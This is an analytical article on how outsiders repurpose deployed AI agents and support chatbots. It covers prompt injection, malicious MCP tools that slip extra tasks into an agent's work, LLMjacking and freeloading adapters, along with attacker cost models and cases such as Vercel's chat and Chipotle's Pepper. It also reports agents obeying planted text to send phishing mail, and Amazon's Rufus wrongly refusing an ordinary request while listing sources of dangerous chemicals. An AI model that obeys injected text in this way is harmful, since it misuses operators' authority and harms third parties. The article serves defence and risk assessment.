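# Repurposing other people's AI agents: what it costs attackers, what it costs everyone else, and how to weigh the risk

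## What a deployed agent is and what an outsider can use it for

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search, send messages, buy things or edit records as well as answer questions. Companies deploy agents for public use to deal with customers, help patients and browse the web. Repurposing an agent means getting it to do a task that an outsider chose, at the expense of the organisation that deployed it. Some outsiders only want free use of a costly model. Others want to use the agent's access to do things such as open a customer's record, pay a refund or send mail from a company address.

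In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US standards agency NIST, asked for advice on securing such systems. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defined an agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools, and excluded chatbots that do not act on their own. Those chatbots still matter for repurposing, because even a chatbot with no tools runs a model at its owner's expense.

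### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop sells garden tools and has a support chat on its website. The shop is the operator, which means it deploys the agent behind the chat and pays for the agent's model use. It rents the model from a model provider, and its software sends text to that provider along with a secret key that identifies the shop's account.

The software begins every conversation with instructions that the customer never sees, which tell the agent to answer questions about orders and products, stay polite, and pass any refund above £50 to a member of staff. The agent can search the help pages and product reviews, look up an order, refund up to £50, send an email from the shop's address, and use a parcel tracker to locate a package. The shop wrote most of these tools itself, but the parcel tracker came from another firm and runs on a tool server, which is software that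 gives an agent a new function. Agents commonly connect to tool servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools. The agent's authority consists of the accounts, records and tools that the shop has opened to it, and its standing with the people it writes to.

When a customer asks where an order is, the shop's software joins the hidden instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model generates text that is either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the software runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an answer.

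Running a model to produce output is called inference. Providers usually bill for it by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, and they charge for both what the model reads and what it writes. Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions and tool descriptions come to 3,000 tokens and the customer's question to 50. On the first call, the model reads 3,050 tokens and writes a 50-token request to look up the order. The second call includes all of that text plus a 200-token order record added by the software, so the model reads 3,300 tokens and then writes a 100-token answer. Before any discount for repeated text, the shop pays for 6,350 tokens of reading and 150 of writing to answer a 50-token question that the customer asked for free.

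Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells a defence against this sort of abuse, charges about $2 for a million ordinary web requests and says that one prompt to an agent on a frontier model can cost $2, which is at the expensive end. Vercel's own documentation assistant, which ran on a smaller model, cost roughly half a cent per request, judging by the peak traffic and daily cost that the company reported. That is still a couple of thousand times the price of an ordinary web request.

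### Who is involved

Model providers already name some of the parties involved. In its account of the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic lists three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its service, and the end users. OpenAI assigns different levels of authority to instructions from itself, developers and users, so that its models have a rule for resolving conflicts. In the shop's case, the user is whoever opens the chat.

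Two more parties matter: the outsider, who wants the agent to do work that the operator did not deploy it to do, and everyone the agent's actions affect. The second group includes people who have never used the agent, such as a customer whose order record a stranger reads or a person who receives a fraudulent email from the shop's address.

An outsider can also be a user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, distinguish malicious users, who talk to the model directly, from external attackers, who tamper with the web pages, data or tool responses the agent depends on. A shop that lets anyone open its chat cannot keep malicious users out. An agent that browses the web for one person is more at risk from external attackers, and that person's accounts are at stake.

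### Why text can redirect a model

The shop's software combines text from different people into one input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces agent hijacking to this step. Current agents generally have to take the developer's trusted instructions and other task material in a single input. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email, file or web page that looks like ordinary data. The agent reads it during a legitimate task and carries out the attacker's task as well, or instead.

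This is a case of prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect when the text sits in material that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 for security staff who knew SQL injection, an older problem in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens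 so far.

Providers train their models to rank some instructions above others, and developers mark outside text as data. David C argues that the underlying technology does not itself separate instructions from data, so these measures make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. The evidence so far supports his view. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which participants attacked 13 frontier models. They found at least one working attack on each model, although some models resisted attacks far better than others.

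Some repurposing needs no injection. If somebody asks the garden shop's agent to write a computer program, the model may just write it, and the shop pays for work it did not intend to fund.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The company wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so the operating system gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records.

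Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records. The user could not have done this himself, but he got a program that had permission to do it for him.

According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not show which one it was using at a given moment. He also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler a new permission. The same can happen to the shop, whose chat may be harmless until a developer adds the refund tool.

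Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he would have none to give for the billing file. A similar approach works for the shop. The agent is in the compiler's position if a customer gives it someone else's order number and the lookup tool accepts any order number. If the tool opens only orders that belong to the logged-in account, the customer can't use it to open anyone else's order, whatever he persuades the model to write.

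The comparison with a compiler only partly holds, because a programmer can fix a compiler to keep its two authorities separate, whereas a model works from a single run of text and has no reliable record of who asked for what. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model could do.

The other difference is purpose. Tymshare's user had no right to touch the billing file, whereas someone who gets the shop's agent to do his homework is allowed to use the chat, but not for homework. A file permission can't record that limit. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider test for such cases. It checks whether the source of the task, the owner of the resource, the purpose the owner allowed and the person who benefits all fit together, very little of which is covered by an ordinary permission check.

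### Four routes

The simplest way to use someone else's agent is to ask it directly. The model handles the message like any other and replies or acts. A program can also send the messages and present a shop's bot to other software as an ordinary model service. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this freeloading when it repackages free access to web assistants and similar products as an independent service, against their terms. Vercel considers open "playgrounds" the most exposed, since the caller controls the prompt, the model and often the settings. A support bot with fixed instructions is a harder target, but Vercel says attackers get models around those instructions cheaply enough to make resale profitable.

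An outsider who cannot or does not want to talk to the agent can plant text in what it reads. For the garden shop, that might be a product review or an email to the support address. The attacker then has to wait until the agent reads the text during someone else's task, when it acts with whatever permissions it has for that task. He may never see a result unless the agent sends something out.

Supplying a tool takes more preparation than planting a review, but it gives the outsider steadier access to the agent, because he receives a request each time the agent uses the tool. Many MCP tools come from third parties, and *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports little checking of who wrote them or what they do. A tool's author controls both the description the model reads and the result the tool returns. Agents choose tools by matching descriptions to the task, so he can word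 the description to get his tool chosen more often, as *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to do. To show how the result can be used, *LeechHijack* describes a hypothetical tool that formats data correctly but adds another problem to its output, which the agent takes for part of the job and solves. The customer gets the right answer, the author gets his problem solved, and the operator pays for the extra tokens. The author needs only a published tool and a network connection.

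In the remaining route, an outsider bypasses the agent and sends requests straight to the model, using either the shop's stolen secret key or a model server that its owner left open to the internet. This is usually called LLMjacking. A stolen key gives access through the shop's account, so the provider checks the key and the account's limits, runs the model and charges the shop. The agent's hidden instructions and tools are not used. Buyers of cheap model access may not know how the reseller got it. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, unprotected support bots and stolen credit cards among the resellers' sources.

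### Three gains

Zeng and colleagues sort the resources an agent can reach into six categories: computing capacity; credentials and permissions; quotas and budgets; identity and trust; information; and channels such as company email and approval workflows. Three headings are enough for weighing the risk.

The simplest use is inference, where the outsider gets model output and somebody else pays for it. With coding agents, this category also includes ordinary computing time, because these agents often have access to servers and graphics processors.

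Authority covers everything the agent is allowed to see and do that the outsider is not. The outsider can use this authority without obtaining it. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal a key but still make calls with it on the outsider's behalf. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of simulated cases, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) was 62 to 84 percentage points higher for using a resource than for obtaining it.

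Cover means that the work appears to come from the operator or the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues got a browsing agent to send phishing emails from its user's account, so the sender's address was genuine. The model provider's records likewise show the shop's account for anything an outsider does with the shop's key or through its chat.

A route offers more or less of each gain depending on whether the outsider can get answers back and whether he can reach the agent's tools. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious tool server could abuse an MCP feature to use up a victim's model quota, plant lasting instructions in the conversation and trigger other tools unseen. That is why the row for supplied tools is the fullest.

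| Route | Inference | Authority | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent directly | Yes; the only real gain if the bot has no tools | Whatever the tools will do for anyone who asks | Provider sees the operator's account; others see its address if the agent sends mail |
| Plant text in what it reads | Possible, but answers are hard to collect | Main gain: the accounts and records open to the agent during that task | Yes, if the agent can send or publish |
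| Supply a tool it loads | Yes; answers go back to the tool's author | Yes, through the agent's other tools | Yes; the extra work sits inside a normal task |
| Bypass the agent | Main gain | None of the agent's tools, only what the stolen key opens | Towards the model provider only |

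## What an attack costs and what it earns

Anyone who repurposes agents for money has to take in more than he spends. A short formula gives his profit:

profit = n(pv − c) − F

An attacker makes n attempts, and a share p of them succeed. Each success is worth v, and each attempt costs c whether or not it succeeds. He also spends F once, before the first attempt, for instance on writing software that lets a coding program use a shop's support chat as its model.

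Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply nearly the same formula to attacks that use language models. They multiply the profit per exploit by the number of people affected, then subtract the cost of finding a weakness and writing the exploit. They call this a toy model, and it leaves out a lot, including the risk of arrest.

If pv is smaller than c, the attacker loses money on average with each attempt, so making more attempts increases the loss. If pv is larger than c, the attacker breaks even after F/(pv − c) attempts and profits from then on.

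### Spreading the one-time cost

Suppose an outsider puts $500 worth of his time into an adapter for the garden shop's chat. He can sell each answer for one cent, the chat gives him a usable answer nine times in ten, and each request costs him 0.1 cents in connection fees, so he earns an average of 0.8 cents per request. After 1,000 requests he is still down $492. He breaks even at 62,500, and after a million he has made $7,500. The initial $500 works out to 50 cents per request over 1,000 requests and 0.05 cents over a million.

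People who call the cost of an attack negligible usually mean c. Vercel, for example, says that resellers of stolen inference have zero marginal inference cost, so one more request adds nothing to their model fees. But the resellers still have to build the adapter, and an attacker whom the operator cuts off after 1,000 requests never earns back the cost of building it.

Even c is never quite zero. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if an attack cost nothing, criminals would run it against everybody all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. He includes the work of finding victims and turning access into money in the cost, and he averages the gain over all attempts, including failures.

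The success rate, p, is easy to overstate because the formula counts an attack as a success only if the attacker gets money and keeps it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got through eight defences against indirect prompt injection about half the time. Suppose an agent comes across the planted text on one visit in ten, obeys it half of those times, and in one in five of the cases where it obeys, makes a payment that nobody reverses. Then p is 1%, but a laboratory that tested only whether the agent obeys the text would report 50%.

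An attacker can tolerate a low p if attempts are cheap. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker whose model reports a non-existent weakness in 10% of cases loses 10% of his takings and can carry on with the rest. A shop could not process refunds with that error rate.

F falls when people share their work, because someone who copies a working adapter avoids almost all of F. Of the 513 open-source freeloading projects that Hou and colleagues examined, 90 shared some development history with another project. One contained all 48 recorded changes from another, and its owner added only three after setting it up.

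Attackers may have to repeat some of this work, though, because an adapter may stop working when the operator changes the product. Hou and colleagues followed 199 projects that were changed at least once in the month they were created, and 110 of them were not changed in the next three months. Some of those may have needed no changes, but others were probably going to stop working.

Conventional attackers also seem to economise on F. Allodi and Massacci modelled attackers who face a large initial cost for each new exploit, and checked the model against a large set of observed mass attacks. The attackers in those data mostly used one weakness per version of a program, preferred weaknesses that were easy to exploit, and were slow to take up new ones. Freeloading is similarly concentrated, with 264 of the 513 projects drawing on at least one of four big web assistants (DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen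 and ChatGPT). This pattern fits the formula, since a developer who wanted to spread his effort over many requests would start with those assistants. It doesn't confirm the formula, because he might also start with them simply because they answer questions on any subject.

### What caps the value of a success

A task is worth no more to an attacker than its substitute price, which is what he would pay to get the same task done in the cheapest other way. If a model provider sells a document summary for two cents, nobody who can buy it there has a reason to pay an outsider three cents for it, or to spend three cents' worth of effort stealing it. For inference, the substitute price is at most the provider's list price per token, and it may be less if a smaller model or one on the attacker's own computer could do the task.

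This cap can be low. In February 2023, Kang, Li and colleagues estimated in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that generating a personalised scam email cost between $0.0064 and $0.016. They put the cost of a human-written email at about $0.10, based on the lowest call-centre wages and the length of a typical call. At those prices, an attacker who stole the inference instead of buying it would have saved less than two cents an email. These figures are out of date, but they show why free tokens alone would not have turned a losing scam into a good business.

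The cap at list price is an inference, which can be tested against what buyers pay. Vercel's example has stolen inference selling at 5 to 10% of list price, and Hou and colleagues mention a reseller that advertises discounts. Both are consistent with the cap. But some buyers can't use the provider, because it has banned them or refuses the work they want done. The provider's list price doesn't set the cap for those buyers, whose alternative is whatever else is on offer. For scams and deepfakes, *The Sutton effect*, a net.wars column on a security economics workshop, mentions "dark LLMs" for as little as $30 a month, which is not a high cap.

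Attackers often have no substitute for the authority they borrow from an agent. An outsider who wants the garden shop to refund an order can't buy that refund from anyone else, and its value to him doesn't depend on the price of tokens. The same goes for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became known in 2025, where the value of an attack depended on whose data it exposed. As Chhabra and colleagues describe it, an email with crafted instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

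Vercel's documentation chat cost about half a cent per request, so a £50 refund is worth roughly as much as ten thousand requests. Even if only one attempt in a thousand produced a refund, an attempt would be worth, on average, about ten times the inference in one request. However, an attacker could make far fewer refund attempts than inference requests, because each refund needs an order to refund and an account to receive the money, and the shop can notice the losses when it checks its accounts.

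Some kinds of authority have a market price. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid roughly $100 to $180 for control of a thousand computers in developed countries, and says that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. At those prices, which are old, an attacker who tricked a coding agent to gain control of any ordinary computer would get something he could buy for less than 20 cents. The market price limits what authority is worth to an attacker unless it is particular to one operator or person, such as access to a given patient's record or the right to send mail from a given company.

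The lack of a cap doesn't make authority valuable either. Herley's main example is the bank password. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and the supply of mules limits the business far more than the supply of passwords does. An attacker who gets an agent to make a payment has the same problem.

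### Vercel's documentation chat

On April 12, 2026, traffic to the AI chat in Vercel's documentation, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, rose to about ten times its normal volume. At the peak, the chat received 1,300 requests a minute, which Vercel says would have cost over $10,000 a day. The requests came through residential proxies, which relay traffic through household internet connections, so limiting requests per address didn't help. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days. Its bot-detection product blocked more than ten thousand in the first minutes, and traffic was back to normal within 24 hours.

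These figures are enough for a rough estimate of both sides' accounts, reading "hundreds of thousands" as 200,000 to 900,000.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a day at the peak rate | 1,300 × 1,440 minutes | 1.87 million |
| Cost to Vercel per request | $10,000 ÷ 1.87 million | about $0.0053 |
| Resale income per day at the peak rate | 5 to 10% of $10,000 | $500 to $1,000 |
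| Vercel's loss per dollar the attacker earns | $10,000 ÷ $1,000 or $500 | $10 to $20 |
| Cost of all bot requests over two days | 200,000 to 900,000 × $0.0053 | about $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Resale income from those requests | 5 to 10% of that cost | about $50 to $500 |

The daily rate overstates the damage. Two full days at the peak rate would have cost $20,000, but the requests Vercel counted would have cost at most a quarter of that. At 1,300 requests a minute, bots would need about two and a half hours to send 200,000 requests and under twelve hours to send 900,000. The actual cost was probably even lower, because the count seems to include requests that Vercel blocked before they reached the model. Vercel sells the product that blocked them, so it has a commercial reason to quote the peak.

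The estimate also assumes that requests cost about the same throughout and that Vercel paid list price. Roughly a tenth of the traffic at the peak would have been ordinary visitors, so the attacker's share of the daily rate would be closer to $9,000. The income estimate is less certain, because the 5 to 10% is Vercel's illustration of how resale could pay, and Vercel doesn't report that this attacker sold anything. The table also assumes that the attacker found a buyer for every answer.

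If the adapter took $500 of work, he would have needed at least two days of sales to pay for it. At these prices he earns between $0.00027 and $0.00053 per request, so he would need 940,000 to 1.9 million sales to recover the $500. He would lose money on every sale if proxies or getting past a check added more than about a twentieth of a cent per request. If he sold the $2 prompts that Vercel describes at the expensive end at the same discount, he would earn 10 to 20 cents each and recover the $500 after 2,500 to 5,000 sales. An open endpoint on an expensive model is therefore a much better target than a documentation chat on a cheap one.

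The operator loses $10 to $20 for each dollar the attacker earns entirely because the attacker resells access at a discount. An attacker who used the answers himself, in place of access he would have bought at list price, would gain a dollar for each dollar on Vercel's bill. He would gain less if he would never have paid for the answers. The operator pays the full bill in either case, so a small gain to the attacker is little reassurance, since $500 a day may be enough to keep someone attacking while the bill runs at $10,000 a day.

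The ratio of the attacker's gain to the victim's loss can't exceed one if the asset is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use takes it away from another. Florêncio and Herley (2013) assume this for most of their analysis in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. Inference billed by the token is roughly rivalrous, but a customer's record is not, because a thief can copy it while the shop still has it. The operator's bill can also be far smaller than the harm. If an outsider uses the shop's agent to send a fraudulent email, the shop may pay a cent for the tokens while the person who believes the email loses hundreds of dollars.

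### Attacks that work but don't pay

The same chapter contains the main objection to worrying about these attacks. Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, asked why most internet users come to no harm even though many ignore security advice. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%.

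Florêncio and Herley say that a mass attacker has to profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but they argue that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield. Nobody may ever run an attack, then, even if it is feasible and would work on plenty of people.

Their version of the formula also has a term for the chance that the service provider steps in after the attack succeeds. A bank may run several checks on a transfer, and the attacker gets nothing if any one of them blocks it. In the shop's case, an agent may accept a false refund claim, but the attacker still gets nothing if a member of staff cancels the payment.

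Finding the right victims can cost more than attacking them. In Herley's example, an attack would succeed against only one target in 10,000, but the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to profit. To reach that rate, the attacker has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. Few such features exist, and without one the attacker spends the budget on targets that earn nothing.

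For agents, this reasoning applies best to planted text. A planted review costs the same whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. But an attacker who writes for any passing agent has to request something that most agents can deliver, and that is seldom worth much. Targeting an agent with access to a company's payroll is worth more, but the attacker has to get the text in front of that agent and usually can't see which agents have such access. A demonstration in which a researcher builds the agent, gives it payroll access and plants the text skips the expensive step of reaching such an agent.

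The objection is weaker for public chats. An outsider can tell whether a support bot is a good target by sending it a few messages. If he only wants inference, he doesn't need to recruit mules, because he can use the bot's answers directly. But each answer is worth little, which holds him back.

This argument is also weaker when value is concentrated and easy to see. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim must be able to recognise victims worth more than average. A hospital or a bank is easy to recognise, so it can't count on being overlooked among many other targets. If its agent tells callers what it can do for them, the attacker also knows which tools to go for.

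Some attackers aren't motivated by money. Florêncio and Herley leave out those driven by curiosity, revenge or the wish for fame, and anyone who is after one particular victim. Half of the freeloading projects that Hou and colleagues found had at most one star on GitHub, where their developers published them, which suggests they weren't thriving businesses. Many of the developers may have written their adapters for fun or for their own use. They have already spent F, whether or not it made sense to, and the operator still pays for the tokens.

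### What falling costs change

The argument that most attacks don't pay depends on their costs, some of which language models have lowered. Herley (2016) classed several confidence tricks as attacks that can't scale, because a scammer could send his first email to millions but a person had to write to everyone who answered. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that a model could take over that correspondence, so one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once.

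Carlini and colleagues make the general argument that models change which attacks are worthwhile. Until now an attacker could hit many people with a crude attack or a few people with a carefully tailored one, because tailoring took human time. If a model does the tailoring, he can hit many people with tailored attacks. It also becomes worthwhile to look for weaknesses in programs with a few thousand users, which never justified a week of a skilled person's time.

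In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from 150 Enron employees for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. By their calculation, the model is the better buy if a password is worth more than 40 cents to the attacker. But Herley thought most stolen passwords were worthless unless they opened a bank account. Carlini and colleagues accept that some of their attacks are still too expensive to run widely, and expect falling model prices to change that. They note that GPT-4o mini was already more precise at this kind of work than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

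Evidence that criminals have changed their habits is thinner. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, McKenzie discusses a scam aimed at programmers that involved a plausible company, several rounds of interviews and a confidentiality agreement. The agreement's sign-in step gave the scammers the victim's main email account. A version of the scam hit at least five people in one programming community within days of Goregaokar writing about the subject. The scammers put a lot of work into targeting ordinary people, but five cases don't establish a trend. Frank on Fraud (2025), a fraud blog, summarises a study that estimated profits of over $300 an hour from automated phishing in some scenarios, whereas traditional phishing often loses money. That figure is second-hand and covers only the favourable scenarios. By contrast, net.wars reports that Collier, Hughes and Thomas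 looked for early effects of AI-written code on the cybercrime business and have found little change so far.

When models get cheaper, stealing an agent's output earns less, because the attacker could buy output of the same quality for less. But a refund or a patient's record is worth as much as before, and the attacker now spends less on writing convincing messages, trying variations and working out which agents are worth his time. Attacks on authority that lose money today could therefore become profitable without any change in the agents. An operator who has dismissed such an attack as uneconomic should redo the calculation when model prices drop, or when somebody publishes a tool that does the preparation for free.

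## Customer-support bots and free assistants used as general-purpose models

Developers have published hundreds of free adapters that let other software use somebody else's AI product as a model service. Nearly all use general chat assistants and coding tools that offer some free access. The stories that made the practice famous in 2026 were about support bots at restaurants and shops, and some of those stories may be false.

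### How a narrow assistant becomes a free model

The instructions that tell a support bot to stick to its company's business don't remove any of the model's abilities, so it can still write code or translate a letter. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, described such instructions as "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism" in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). He added that the software checks whether a session is valid but not what the visitor wants.

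A visitor who types programming questions into a support chat gets one answer at a time and has to copy each one out by hand. Running a coding program on the chat requires an adapter. Coding programs send requests in one of a few standard formats, such as OpenAI's, and each request contains the whole conversation as a list of messages. A support chat typically expects a single message from its own web page. The adapter combines the list into one message, sends it as the web page would, and converts the answer into the format the coding program expects.

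Hou and colleagues found this kind of rewriting on 794 of the 1,588 inference paths they examined. An inference path is a route through a project's code that carries a request to an AI product and returns the answer. On 210 paths, the adapter also imitated tool use. A coding program needs tool requests, such as a request to open a file, in a fixed format, but a chat product returns ordinary text. The adapter finds the request in the text and reformats it, so the coding program can open the file on the freeloader's own computer without using the operator's tools.

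An adapter can't add abilities that the bot lacks. Some support bots only match the customer's message to a list of known questions and return a prewritten answer, so no adapter could get them to write a computer program.

### Chipotle's Pepper

The best-known case concerns Pepper, the support bot that the US restaurant chain Chipotle launched on Facebook Messenger in 2020. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app demand* (2025) presented Pepper as one of the company's uses of AI, but that doesn't establish whether it generates text, since companies also use the term for bots that only match questions to answers.

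In March 2026, a post that appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service AI agent, answering coding questions went viral. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) attributes the post to Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket. The article also lists Docket among the firms whose products test AI agents, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject. The article, dated March 24, says Chipotle had already fixed the problem.

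Sally Evans, Chipotle's external communications manager, told CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". If that was true, Chipotle had nothing to fix. But Evans didn't answer when CIO asked what Pepper does use and why Chipotle thought the image was fake. The apparent author of the post didn't reply to CIO either.

Then, on June 4, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* described a project called Chipotlai Max. A developer named Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat page communicated with its server and built a model service on top of it. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then made Pepper the default model in a copy of OpenCode, a free coding program, and published the result, which had 824 GitHub stars when Gizmodo wrote about it. Gizmodo says Chipotle quickly changed its system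 to stop this, but the project page still described Pepper as live when *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted it a day later.

Gizmodo treats the March claim as true and doesn't mention Chipotle's denial, so its article can't be used to check either one. No one disputes that Chipotlai Max exists, and Hou and colleagues list Pepper among the services that freeloading projects use. However, they judged projects by reading the code, without running it. None of these accounts reports an independent test in which Pepper wrote a program, or gives figures for use or for Chipotle's costs.

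The denial is hard to reconcile with the project, because a coding program connected to a bot that returns only prepared answers would be useless. Either the denial was wrong, or Chipotle changed the bot between April and June, or the project never worked as its developers described. The last explanation is somewhat less likely because anyone could have tried the project while Pepper's chat was open. According to Gizmodo and the project page, Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. This doesn't establish whether Pepper could do more than return prepared answers, because a conversation system can pass questions to another firm's language model.

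Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo doubted that using Pepper this way broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised computer access. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password and compared the practice to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said that damages would be hard to quantify and that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. She saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's open invitation, elsewhere on the project page, to do the same to bots at Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia, because such an invitation is evidence of intent.

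### McDonald's and Amazon

In April 2026, people on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code. According to Fast Company, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. The magazine also cites an unnamed source who said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent. An anonymous account of a company's own investigation is weak evidence, but it is stronger than a single image that many people reposted, so there is no good reason to treat the McDonald's story as a real case.

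The claims about Amazon are better supported, because CIO itself reproduced the misuse. Visitors had got Amazon's customer service bot to write code for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard programming exercise, and to give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CX Foundation links a similar March 6 post to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and says Rufus was still answering off-topic requests later that month. The post refers to "Amazon customer support", so the reports may not all concern the same bot.

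Fast Company gives more detail on Rufus, mostly second-hand. Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that it ran on Anthropic's Claude, and claimed that Amazon kept it on topic with a simple keyword filter, which they could get past. In one researcher's test, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. A filter can evidently block ordinary customers' requests without preventing misuse. The reports describe people typing questions into a chat, which costs Amazon far less than a coding program that sends requests all day.

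### The November 2026 freeloading study

Hou and colleagues searched systematically for adapters. They counted a project only if it got free model use through a product's web page or dedicated client, for example through a free tier, a trial or promotional credits. The project also had to accept requests from other software through its own interface, pass them to the product's model and return the model's answers. They excluded projects that relied only on paid subscriptions, official developer interfaces or models on the user's own machine.

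They began by searching GitHub, Google, Reddit and the forum LINUX DO by hand, and collected 100 GitHub repositories, each holding one project's code. Two researchers judged 30 of them together to settle the rules for which qualified, and judged the other 70 separately. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 100, 76 qualified, and the researchers used those to design a wider search.

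| Stage of the wider search | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Distinct results from 24 GitHub searches | 5,181 |
| Lists of links and tutorials removed | 5,032 |
| Code offers an interface in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini format | 1,216 |
| Requests reach a model and its answers come back | 767 |
| The product's own documentation shows that this use is free | 510 |
| Researchers confirm the result by reading the code | 507 |
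| Final set, with the first 76 added and duplicates removed | 513 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, traced the requests through the code, and people then checked all 510 projects that passed. They also checked 100 of the roughly 4,500 rejected repositories and found that two should have passed. At that rate, the screening would have missed around 90 projects, although two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

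The screening is slightly looser than the definition of freeloading, because its three conditions are technical and don't test whether a project breaks the provider's terms. A developer who writes an adapter for his own use counts the same as a reseller, as does one who uses a product whose terms don't cover adapters.

The 513 projects contain 1,588 inference paths to 64 services. The number of paths overstates the variety, because a project that can return an answer either all at once or piece by piece may be counted twice. Grouping paths by project, service, request format and method of access leaves 682 groups. Neither number measures use, because a path shows only that the code can reach a service, and the researchers could not see how many requests anyone sent along it.

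Developers created 477 of the projects, or 93.0%, in 2026. The monthly number rose from 41 in July to 78 in August and 91 in September, and was 84 in October. Some of this growth may be an artefact. More than half of the repositories (283) contain changes older than the repository itself, so some of the code predates 2026. The search also couldn't find older projects that had since been deleted, although a very large number of them would have to be missing for the true trend to be flat.

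Few of these projects attracted much attention. Most (383) had fewer than ten stars and the median was one, while the top ten had 89.0% of all stars. The three most popular were a plugin, an account manager and a gateway to many services, all of which have uses besides freeloading. Their star counts, more than 75,000 for the plugin alone, are therefore a poor measure of the number of freeloaders.

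### Few of the sources are support bots

Of the 64 services, only Pepper is clearly a company's support bot. One or two others, such as uhelp.ai, are hard to classify, and the rest are mostly general chat products and coding tools. The researchers found 105 projects that used DeepSeek's web chat, 86 that used Gemini's, 57 Qwen's and 37 ChatGPT's. Five months after Dezendorf made his invitation, none of the four companies that Gizmodo names from it appears on the list.

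The search may have missed some support-bot adapters, because its queries were about free model access and turning web chats into model services, and an adapter's description might not mention either. People who make money from such an adapter also have a reason to keep it private. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) lists support bots among resellers' sources, but it draws on the same investigation as Willison, so it isn't independent evidence.

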